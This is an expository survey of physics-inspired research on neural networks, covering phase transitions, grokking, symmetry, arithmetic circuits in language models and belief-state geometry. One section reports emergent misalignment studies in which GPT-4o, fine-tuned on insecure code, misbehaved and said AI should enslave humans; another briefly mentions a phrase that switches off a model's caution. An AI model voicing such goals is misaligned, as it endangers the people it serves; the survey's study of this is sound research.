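λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

where β = 1/ln n sets how freely the weights wander. For a loss of w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ), so the formula correctly gives 1/2. For w⁴ the rise is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. The method also works on deep linear networks, for which theorists know the true values. In other networks the result depends on the sampler's settings, so changes during one training run are more trustworthy than the value itself.

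In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues followed this estimate through the training of a small two-layer language model. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then checked separately what the model had learned in each. It first learned which tokens commonly follow each other, then longer common phrases, and then, in turn, the two parts of the induction circuit. Since the researchers had not used the model's behaviour to set the boundaries, the match between the stages and what the model learned is fair evidence that λ reflects real changes in the model.

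The link to the theory is looser because the theory describes transitions that occur as an ideal learner sees more data. A real network follows gradient descent, which may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues compared the ideal learner with gradient descent in the toy model of superposition. Both moved from simple arrangements with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss, through the same regular polygons. This supports the theory in a system small enough to solve.

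### Order parameters for misbehaviour

Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. Later that year Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in small open models by training a tiny added component that pushes the activations in a single direction. That direction rotated abruptly during training, which they described as a phase transition.

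The physicists Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch asked what changes in such a transition. Magnets have an obvious order parameter, but a language model's answers can change in many ways. They measured statistically how much the model's answers differed before and after each point in training. They then had another language model judge the answers on plain-English questions, such as whether an answer is aligned with human values or wordy. Because the verdicts are based only on the answers, they cannot differ more between two versions of the model, by this measure, than the answers do. Comparing the two differences therefore shows how much of the whole transition each question captures.

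This guards against choosing a single measure because it happens to jump. Arnold and Lörch also found that the model's behaviour changed later than one would guess from the peak in gradient size, a common warning sign. Their order parameters are well defined but are still plotted against training time, so the results cannot show whether the change becomes sharper in larger models.

### A test with size

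Physicists normally tell a phase transition from a steep change by repeating the measurement at several sizes. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They treated the modulus as the size and the share of pairs used for training as the control variable, and they kept the network fixed. Their order parameter is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five strongest directions of the network's internal representations to the variance in all the others. It is 0 if the five directions hold half of the variance and 2.2 if they hold 90%.

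They trained 50 networks at each of 130 combinations of modulus and training share. The networks in each set differed only in their starting weights and the randomness of training. The change became steeper as the modulus increased. They also calculated a ratio that physicists use to locate critical points in magnets. This ratio should be the same for every size at the threshold. The curves crossed at a training share of about 39%, and at about 42% in a second, finer survey with moduli up to 397.

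Another test is whether the peak in the spread between networks keeps growing with size, as it does at a true transition, or levels off, as it does in a smooth change. A curve that keeps growing fitted much better, with a likelihood about 4,400 times higher in the finer survey. But that survey had only six sizes, the largest less than three times the smallest, and Bi and colleagues tried just one formula for each kind of curve. They could not determine whether the transition is first-order, as Rubin and colleagues' theory would suggest.

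Grokking may also not occur in the limit of very large size. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* reports experiments on a related task, x^y modulo m, with m as high as 1,997. Grokking occurred mainly at intermediate values of m. At the largest values, networks that learned the task generalised without much delay. This is compatible with Bi and colleagues' result, which concerns a network's final state, not how long the network takes to reach it. But it suggests that the threshold and the delay, which researchers usually discuss together, need separate explanations.

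### What a claim needs

A claim that a network undergoes a phase transition should meet four requirements, and the cases differ in which they meet.

| Requirement | A case that meets it | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A control variable with a threshold | The share of sums used for training in the digit-adding network | Emergent misalignment plotted against training time |
| An order parameter that does not create the jump | The overlap between a neuron's weights and the feature | Success on all ten tokens |
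| A change that sharpens with size | Modular addition with increasing moduli | Two features in one dimension |
| A prediction made in advance | Ungrokking below a critical amount of data | The five-frequency measures of modular addition |

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Nanda and colleagues used measures that depend on frequencies they could identify only after training, and they wrote that they could not predict when the jump would come. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) has more success with the narrower question of whether a network will eventually grok, which it predicts from oscillations in the early loss curve.

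Researchers could test emergent misalignment in the same way by varying the share of harmful examples in the training data, measuring misalignment with Arnold and Lörch's questions, and checking whether a threshold appears and sharpens across several model sizes. They could then use the smaller models to predict the threshold for a larger one before training it.

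## Symmetry as an explanation of what networks learn, 2021 to 2026

Many phase transitions break a symmetry. In the Ising model, reversing every arrow leaves the energy the same, yet below the critical temperature most arrows point the same way. Physicists have looked for similar symmetries in neural networks' weights, tasks and training data. The results on weights are the most exact, but they explain the least about what a network has learned.

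### A conserved quantity in training

The simplest network with a symmetry of this kind has two weights in a row, a and b, and turns an input x into abx. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. Suppose x is 1 and the target is t, so the error is e = ab − t and the loss is e²/2. The slope of the loss is eb for a and ea for b. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a changes at the rate −eb and b at the rate −ea. Then a² and b² both change at the rate −2eab, so a² − b² never changes.

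We can use this to predict where training will end. Infinitely many pairs of weights multiply to 3.75, but a network that starts at a = 2 and b = 0 has a² − b² = 4, so gradient flow can only take it to a = 2.5 and b = 1.5.

Real training takes finite steps, so it does not conserve a² − b² exactly. One update of both weights multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²e², where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the first step lowers a² − b² from 4 to 3.44, and training ends near a = 2.38 and b = 1.57. Weight decay also breaks the conservation law by shrinking a² − b² exponentially towards zero. Noise from training on small batches breaks it only in combination with finite steps, because the slopes for every batch have the same symmetry.

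Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived such laws for three symmetries that are common in large networks.

| Change that leaves the output the same | Where it occurs | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the same number to a set of weights | Weights that feed a softmax | Their sum |
| Multiplying a set of weights by the same factor | Neurons with batch normalisation, which adjusts their values to a standard spread | The sum of their squares |
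| Multiplying one set and dividing another | Weights into and out of a ReLU neuron | The difference between the two sums of squares |

The laws resemble a theorem Emmy Noether published in 1918, which links symmetries to conserved quantities in mechanics. The match is not exact because gradient flow lacks the momentum of a moving body. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) extends the theorem by treating the loss as potential energy and the learning rule as kinetic energy. In that description, batch normalisation in effect adjusts the step size automatically.

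Kunin and colleagues also calculated how finite steps and weight decay break each conservation law. Their calculated curves almost perfectly matched those measured during the training of VGG-16, a 16-layer image network. Physicists who modelled economies had assumed that money is conserved, but in network training the conservation laws and their violations both follow from the known update rule.

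However, most of the curves were not forecasts, because the equations for the second and third symmetries use slope sizes recorded during training. Two predictions require only the training settings. The sum of the weights feeding a softmax should decay exponentially at a rate set by weight decay. Weights with batch normalisation should eventually turn at a steady speed, because each step lengthens them slightly and weight decay shortens them. With a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, they turn by about a quarter of a degree per step if we ignore noise.

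These laws concern the part of training that doesn't affect the output. A user couldn't tell the network at end point (2.5, 1.5) from the one at (2.38, 1.57). Kunin and colleagues could describe 12,751 combinations of weights in one version of VGG-16, but none of these combinations shows what the network detects in a picture.

The conserved quantities can still affect whether training is stable. Gradient descent can settle only where the curvature of the loss is at most 2/η. In our two-weight example, the curvature at a solution is a² + b², which is 8.5 at the end point of gradient flow. With a step size of 0.25, the limit is 8, so training cannot settle until a² − b² falls below 2.78. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, studied this model and two other kinds of two-layer network. They showed that in the two-weight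 model, large steps cause oscillations that push the weights towards balance. The push stops when the oscillations stop, which usually leaves some imbalance.

### Symmetry breaking as a theory of learning

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that symmetries of the weights are the main cause of sudden jumps in training, of networks' preference for simple solutions, and of the abstract representations in their later layers.

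Ziyin and colleagues start from the fact that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, does not change the network's output. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical updates, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one neuron fewer. The network can learn something more complex only if the two neurons separate, which breaks the symmetry. Weight decay and noise can push them back together. The team trained a small network from weights near zero, where its neurons were almost identical, and found that the loss fell fastest around the times pairs of neurons separated.

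They also tested a network without the swapping symmetry. An ordinary network trained on a standard set of small pictures ended up with nearly identical internal representations for all pictures in the same class, but the version without the symmetry kept much more variation. This is better evidence than the matching times, although one simple way to remove the symmetry is to build fixed random numbers into the network, which may have other effects. For deep linear networks, they proved that noisy gradient descent produces matching representations in different networks, even though infinitely many non-matching solutions fit the data equally well.

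Ziyin and colleagues acknowledged that most of their examples need weight decay or noise as well as symmetry, that some of the phenomena can occur without symmetry, and that something more fundamental might lie behind it. The later version of their paper has a more cautious title, *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory*. Nearly every network has these symmetries, so they cannot by themselves explain why one network learns in jumps and another learns smoothly, or why the same network groks with one training set and not with another. The theory has to include the data to explain these differences.

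### Networks that multiply permutations

The rotations that Nanda and colleagues found in a network trained on modular addition come from a symmetry of the task. The turns of a clock hand form a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and each can be undone. Researchers could use tasks built from other groups to check whether networks exploit symmetry in general or only in modular addition.

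There are six ways to rearrange three cards in a row. We can leave them alone, swap two of them (three ways), or move all three round in a cycle (two ways). These six permutations form a group. The order in which we combine them matters, unlike in addition, because swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used representation theory to explain how networks multiply permutations. Representation theory studies how to replace group elements with numbers or matrices that multiply in the same way. The simplest replacement for our six permutations is their sign. Each single swap becomes −1 and the other three permutations become +1, so two swaps in succession give (−1) × (−1) = +1. A more informative replacement treats the cards as the corners of an equilateral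 triangle. Each permutation then becomes a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can write as a 2 × 2 matrix.

In this account, a network turns the two input permutations into matrices and multiplies them. To score each candidate answer, it multiplies the product by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal of the result. If the candidate is right, the result is the identity matrix and the total is as high as possible.

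| Candidate answer | Score from the sign | Score from the triangle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct permutation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The two others with the same sign | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The three with the opposite sign | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The networks in these experiments worked with permutations of five objects. There are 120 of these, which makes 14,400 ordered pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which researchers train the network on a random 40% of the pairs and test it on the other 8,640. The test pairs are new combinations of permutations the network has already seen, so it has to learn the rule.

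With five objects, the equivalent of the triangle is a set of 4 × 4 matrices called the standard representation. Its score for a candidate permutation is the number of objects the candidate puts in the right place, minus one. The correct answer scores 4, and the best wrong answer scores 2, because a wrong permutation misplaces at least two objects.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the sign and standard scores explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with just those two scores reduced the loss on test pairs by 70%. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that encoded the product in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 a network would get by guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

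Chughtai and colleagues then compared networks across seven groups and two network designs, and found that all of them seemed to use the same general method. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different representations. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than its product with the sign representation, even though the product has a wider margin, with 4 for the correct answer and at most 1 for a wrong one. Chughtai and colleagues called this mix of a shared method and varying representations weak universality, and concluded that studying one network is not enough to know what another has learned. In physics, universality lets a theorist ignore such details, but an interpretability researcher may need them.

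### Cosets

The weak point of this account was the multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues found the product in the hidden layer, but it accounted for only about 11% of the variation in most of the neurons. They explained in detail how ReLU neurons might multiply for only one case, the sign. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task, along with permutations of six objects, and concluded that the networks used a different method.

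Their account uses subgroups, smaller groups inside the full one. Of the six permutations, the two that leave card 3 in place form a subgroup. The others fall into sets of the same size, called cosets, according to where they send card 3. A network can work out a product through a series of tests about cosets, such as whether card 3 ends up in the first position.

A pair of neurons can check, without multiplying matrices, whether card 3 ends up first after permutation b and then permutation a. With the places numbered 1, 2 and 3, the neurons take the number of the place where b puts card 3 and subtract the number of the place from which a fills the first place. The difference is zero exactly when card 3 ends up first. One neuron is active if the difference is positive, and the other if it is negative. When either is active, the output layer lowers the score of every answer that puts card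 3 first. After enough checks like this, the correct answer is the only one whose score has not been lowered.

Stander and colleagues tested the account by altering trained networks. The account implies, for instance, that a neuron would work better if it replaced negative numbers with their absolute values instead of with zero. The loss fell when they made that change.

Much of the evidence for the first account fits this one too. Any quantity that depends only on where one object goes lies entirely within the standard representation, apart from a constant. Under either account, then, that representation will explain much of a neuron's activity, and removing it should ruin the network. The two groups had looked at much the same structure but described different algorithms.

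*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both descriptions left out much of what happens inside the networks, and combines them into a fuller one. It also sets a stricter test, which is that a complete explanation should make it possible to prove that a network is accurate without running every input. If the explanation misses something important, the proof will guarantee little or nothing. For five objects, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks, even though the task's rule is completely known. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the explanation.

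### The clock and the pizza

Researchers had a similar dispute about modular addition. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas reported that some networks add by a method they called the pizza algorithm instead of by rotation, which they called the clock algorithm.

A pizza network places the two numbers on a circle and takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 and 3 + 11 both give 2. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210°, and the midpoint between 3 and 11 is directly opposite, at 30°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, like finding a slice of pizza.

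A pizza network's scores, unlike a clock network's, should depend on how far apart the two inputs are, because the midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle is at the centre and gives no direction. Zhong and colleagues measured this and found that networks with ordinary attention mostly behaved like clocks, while those whose attention was always split equally between the two numbers behaved like pizzas. Some networks appeared to use both methods at once.

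In 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* claimed that all these networks follow a common scheme based on cosets. The scheme resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if an hour on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4, it must be 5 o'clock. The modulus in the earlier experiments, 113, is prime, so it has no useful subgroups, only approximate ones. A neuron whose wave repeats 14 times over 113 numbers is most active at roughly every eighth number, so its activity indicates the number's approximate remainder when divided by 8. Several such neurons with different waves are enough to identify the answer.

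The scheme predicted that the number of different waves should grow only as the logarithm of the modulus, and this held in the networks. Later in 2025, an overlapping group of researchers compared the shapes that whole clusters of neurons form across hundreds of networks. They concluded that networks with ordinary attention and networks with equal attention learn the same algorithm after all.

Part of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes, since universality is easier to find in a less detailed description. The remainder scheme fits more networks than the clock because it leaves open how neurons combine the inputs. That makes it useful for predicting how many waves a network needs, but less useful for predicting which inputs will give weak scores.

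### Why months form a circle

Language models place the twelve months in a circle, in calendar order, even though nobody gives them the multiplication table of a group. Some researchers suggested that the circle helps models answer questions such as which month comes five months after November, as in the clock algorithm. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed that the circle also appears in much simpler models that never answer questions. The Simons Collaboration on the physics of learning paid for part of the work.

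The simpler models are word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers based on which other words occur near it. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ the probabilities of each word. The association between them is

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance would suggest. If we multiply the lists for two words number by number and add up the results, we get approximately this association.

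Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months depends mostly on how far apart they are. Shifting every month by the same amount therefore changes the associations little, which is a symmetry of the data. An example with the four seasons shows why this symmetry leads to a circle. Suppose a season's association is 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbour and 0 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average, 1, leaves 1, 0 and −1. Four arrows of length 1, each a quarter turn from the last, have these values as their dot products, so the seasons must lie at four evenly spaced points on a circle.

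For the twelve months, the largest pair of components traces a circle once a year. Smaller pairs go round two, three or more times a year, which adds ripples to the circle. Karkada and colleagues derived a formula for the size of each ripple. They also predicted that historical years, which have no cycle, should form an open, rippled curve. Plotting any two of its components against each other should give the looping figures that two oscillations of different frequencies produce. When we estimate a date from the largest components, the squared error should fall in inverse proportion to the number of components we use. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched these predictions, and the internal representations of language models had similar shapes.

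In the most informative experiment, Karkada and colleagues deleted the apparent cause of the circle, every association between one month and another, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words are also linked to the season, as "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of such words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The symmetry therefore belongs to a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects much of the vocabulary. Hidden variables had misled physicists who took Zipf's law as a sign of criticality, but Karkada and colleagues identified the variable and showed what it does.

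The proofs apply to word embeddings, and they are extended to large language models on the grounds that the two resemble each other. But language models also use context, which the theory leaves out. For example, "May" is ambiguous, and when a prompt makes its meaning clear, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. The theory explains why a circle exists but doesn't show that a model uses it, so finding a circle is weak evidence that the model is doing arithmetic on it.

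### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the argument to other symmetries, using the same representation theory as the work on permutations. They tested it on months, chords and stars.

The chord data came from Bach's 371 chorales. Moving all the music up by the same interval, or turning it upside down so that major and minor chords swap, should leave the associations between chords roughly the same. This symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the associations between the 24 major and minor chords, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The theory predicts that the main component of the embedding is the circle of fifths, the order in which musicians arrange keys by how closely they are related. The predicted and actual positions had a cosine similarity of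 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Earlier in 2026, Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere. If the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere plus finer patterns, called spherical harmonics, which correspond to the ripples in the circle of months. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in five of the seven models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had studied. In one large model, the positions on the sphere matched the real sky with a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled stars.

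They also looked for the sphere in ordinary text, where the evidence is weaker. From 24 astronomy books, they kept the four whose word associations correlated significantly with positions in the sky. About one book in 20 would pass such a test by chance, so four is more than we would expect, but choosing books this way favours the result. The similarity in those four was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled stars. They calculated that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would raise the similarity to the language model's level.

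Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will have no such symmetry. Months, chords and stars are unusual in having a regular order that writers or composers follow closely. "Justice", "promise" and "regret" have no obvious transformation that leaves their associations unchanged. Kunin and Karkada, writing with Simon and colleagues, want a theory of learning to be "explicit about what it cannot" describe. The work on data symmetry meets that standard well.

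### Defining interpretability by symmetry

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed using symmetry to define an interpretable network, rather than only to explain networks. They wanted a definition that researchers could test and design for, and set four conditions.

Their main condition is that a person can predict the model's outputs. If the person translates an input into human terms and works out the answer, the result should match the model's output, translated into human terms. No one can check this for every input, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. They therefore also require the model to reduce its input to the information that matters for the task. Its concepts must have the same meaning in the model as they do for the person, and it must combine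 them by a kind of rule the person can follow.

In June 2026, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues published a follow-up, *The Standard Interpretable Model*, whose name alludes to the Standard Model of particle physics. They reduced the list to three conditions and turned each into a constraint on a network's training or design. They built language models under these constraints that matched the performance of equivalent ordinary ones, and concluded that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models.

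Most of the researchers involved are computer scientists, so the search for symmetry has spread beyond physicists. The search has also changed, because designers choose the conditions for interpretability, while the pendulum's symmetry doesn't depend on anyone's choice. A trained network may not meet those conditions.

Such a definition may also overlook structure that breaks the symmetries. In Storan and colleagues' data, distance in the calendar explained 87% of the variation in the associations between months, and anything special about December is in the remaining 13%. In a model that people depend on, the exception may matter most, such as a phrase that switches off the model's usual caution. Barbiero's groups can answer that their constraints also measure how far a model departs from each symmetry. But that helps only if the test inputs include the phrase, and it doesn't explain what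 the phrase does.

A definition of interpretability that requires a model's concepts to match human ones has a similar problem. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that went beyond existing chess knowledge, and grandmasters improved after studying them. This definition would count those concepts as uninterpretable, although they were the ones players could learn the most from.

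Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would rather base interpretability on causal inference, the study of what evidence can establish about causes. They distinguish between showing that an internal pattern accompanies a behaviour, that changing the pattern changes the behaviour, and what would have happened in a particular case if the pattern had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim is not enough to justify the next. They also stress that several explanations may fit everything a researcher has tried, as happened with representations and cosets. Only an experiment for which the explanations predict different results can separate them. Symmetry helps in designing such an experiment when the explanations predict different symmetries in the outputs, as they did for the clock and the pizza.

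## Simple laws and messy mechanisms in language models, 2024 to 2026

The networks that researchers have analysed most thoroughly each perform a single task, such as multiplying permutations or doing modular addition. A language model learns to predict text and picks up arithmetic along the way. Physicists and others have found some of the same kinds of regular structure in language models, but they disagree about how much of a model's behaviour this structure explains and whether studying it could reveal rare but dangerous failures.

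### Two accounts of addition

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. They studied four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. To find the parts that mattered, they copied activations recorded on one problem into the model while it worked on another and measured how the answer changed, a method called activation patching. When they replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit they found with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough.

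Many of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns. One neuron in Llama 3 is most active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, so it helps with 226 − 68. If other neurons favoured answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get support from both, and neurons for a few more patterns would single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on calculations that fit it fell from 95% to 66% on average, a bigger drop than on other calculations.

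A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models add by rotation, as small networks do in modular addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with partial funding from IAIFI. In their account, a model places each number along a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, forming a combined shape they call a helix. To add 27 and 35, the model adds their angles on each circle. On the circle of period 10, 27 is 0.7 of the way round and 35 is 0.5. Together they make one full turn plus 0.2, so the last digit is 2. On the circle of period 100, 0.27 and 0.35 of a turn add up to 0.62, which gives the approximate size of the answer.

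They tested the helix by patching it into GPT-J in place of the real activations for a number. This raised the correct answer's score 86% as much as patching in the real activations did, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. When they replaced the input to each of the 4,587 most important neurons with a fitted formula made of straight lines and waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance. But they could not find the step in which the model combines two rotations into one. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix also did worse than a generic summary of the activations.

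The 96% shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right parts of the model, which could still be working by rotation. The 75% comes from a direct test of the formulas, but each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, enough to fit many repeating patterns. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts research on arithmetic into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. The camps partly overlap, because a neuron that is active only for even numbers follows a simple rule and also traces a wave of period 2.

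### Adding months in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Language models arrange the months in a circle, as Karkada and colleagues explained, so a model could instead find the answer by turning halfway round it. In Llama, the circle is present where the model reads the word "August", but not where it does the sum.

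The evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Across all the questions about months, such patches made the model give the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never made it name a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group indicates the answer's position on one circle. The two neurons with period 2, for example, distinguish odd sums from even ones. Switching off only those two made the model more likely to give an answer off by one.

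This largely reconciles the two earlier accounts. Each neuron follows a simple rule of the kind on Nikankin's list, and each group of neurons does the arithmetic of one of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles. The measurements still differ too much to rank the accounts by the share of behaviour they explain.

| Source | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Switched off the neurons for one rule, in Llama 3 8B | Accuracy on calculations the rule covers fell from 95% to 66% |
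| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replaced neurons' inputs with formulas, in GPT-J | About 75% of performance remained |
| Feucht and colleagues | Switched off 28 neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24% |
| Feucht and colleagues | Switched off all the other neurons in the same layer | Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 86% |

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit like this is a reason to trust a model on sums it has not seen, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the answer. But the circuit can fail to control the answer. When Llama gave the wrong month, patching showed that it had often computed the right sum. For "twenty months after October", it could reach 30 but fail to convert that to June. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama converts the sum to a month, and they studied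 only one model.

### A fractal predicted in advance

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the circles by looking at a model's activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues worked out what they should find before looking, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They used computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the physics of chaotic systems and that Shalizi, the critic of econophysics, helped develop.

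Suppose a source produces a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who knows the cycle but starts watching at a random point has to work out where in the cycle the source is. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the coin toss comes next. After 1 and then 0, two possibilities are equally likely: the 0 was the coin toss and a 0 comes next, or the 1 was the coin toss and a 1 comes next. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either sequence, but the observer's beliefs about the source are different, and so are the best predictions for later symbols.

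The observer's probabilities for the source's possible states make up a belief state. If η is the list of those probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities that the source produces symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, then seeing x changes the belief to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

This is Bayes' rule. When a source has three states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For one such source, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

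Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict this source's symbols. They then used linear regression to find a two-dimensional projection of its 64-dimensional activations that matched the beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from just any data.

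For the source that produces the fractal, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal. A more informative source produces two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-symbol probabilities poorly (0.31), so the network had kept information useful only for predicting later symbols. In this case the beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers, which fits the theory, since the last layer only has to predict the next symbol.

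### Beyond small networks

The small transformers had been trained only on the source they were predicting. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six open language models, with up to nine billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters from each of 40 artificial sources. They designed 30 of the sources themselves, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The models learned to predict the letters as they processed the prompts, and a linear regression recovered the belief states from their activations with R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

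For most kinds of source, the regression also scored surprisingly well on letters generated with no memory, or with a memory of just one letter, so high scores are easier to get than they seem. The difference in scores between the real and simplified sequences is better evidence, and it was larger for the sources where the theory predicted it would be. Balcells and colleagues also changed the models' activations to insert a different belief at the last ten positions. The predictions shifted to what that belief implied, and random beliefs had no such effect. But a belief includes the probabilities of the next letter, and changing those alone might have produced the shift. It is still unknown whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

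All these sources are far simpler than English. For a more realistic test, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions at every token. The direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but sometimes moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. A new, smaller model then trained on the text alone, without access to the directions.

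The regression recovered the new model's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, with no ring to learn, still scored 0.41. Most of the new model's score therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 could reflect knowledge of how the direction moves. The correct order of the directions fitted the new model's activations better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but the ring accounted for only 38% of the variation between the directions. Belief-state theory has so far done best where researchers built the data source themselves, and natural language has no known list of states to compare with a model's activations.

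### Do different models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. If this were true, an explanation of one model could apply to other models, much as universality lets physicists apply one theory to many magnets.

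Researchers can test for convergence by giving two models the same 1,000 items and comparing how each model arranges them. One measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Unrelated models would share about one in a hundred of these neighbours by chance. Other measures compare the arrangements as a whole.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected both kinds of measure for the scores that unrelated representations would get. The apparent convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappeared, since much of it depended on the models' width and depth, but the agreement between neighbourhoods remained.

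In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argued that this comparison had changed two things at once, because the overall measures differed from the neighbourhood measures in scale and also required distances to match. Suppose one model places a dog, a horse and a car at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a cat, and another places them at 1, 10 and 11. Both models put the three in the same order, but at different distances. The researchers tested scale and distance separately and found convergence in the relations between items, both across the whole arrangement and within neighbourhoods. The convergence weakened at both scales as they applied stricter requirements on distance.

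Capable models seem to represent the same things as related, but the distances between those things match much less closely across models. Physicists can check a claim of universality by measuring a critical exponent, but representations have no comparable number. A researcher applying an explanation of one model to another needs to know whether it depends on relations or on exact distances.

### Bounding the effect of discarded detail

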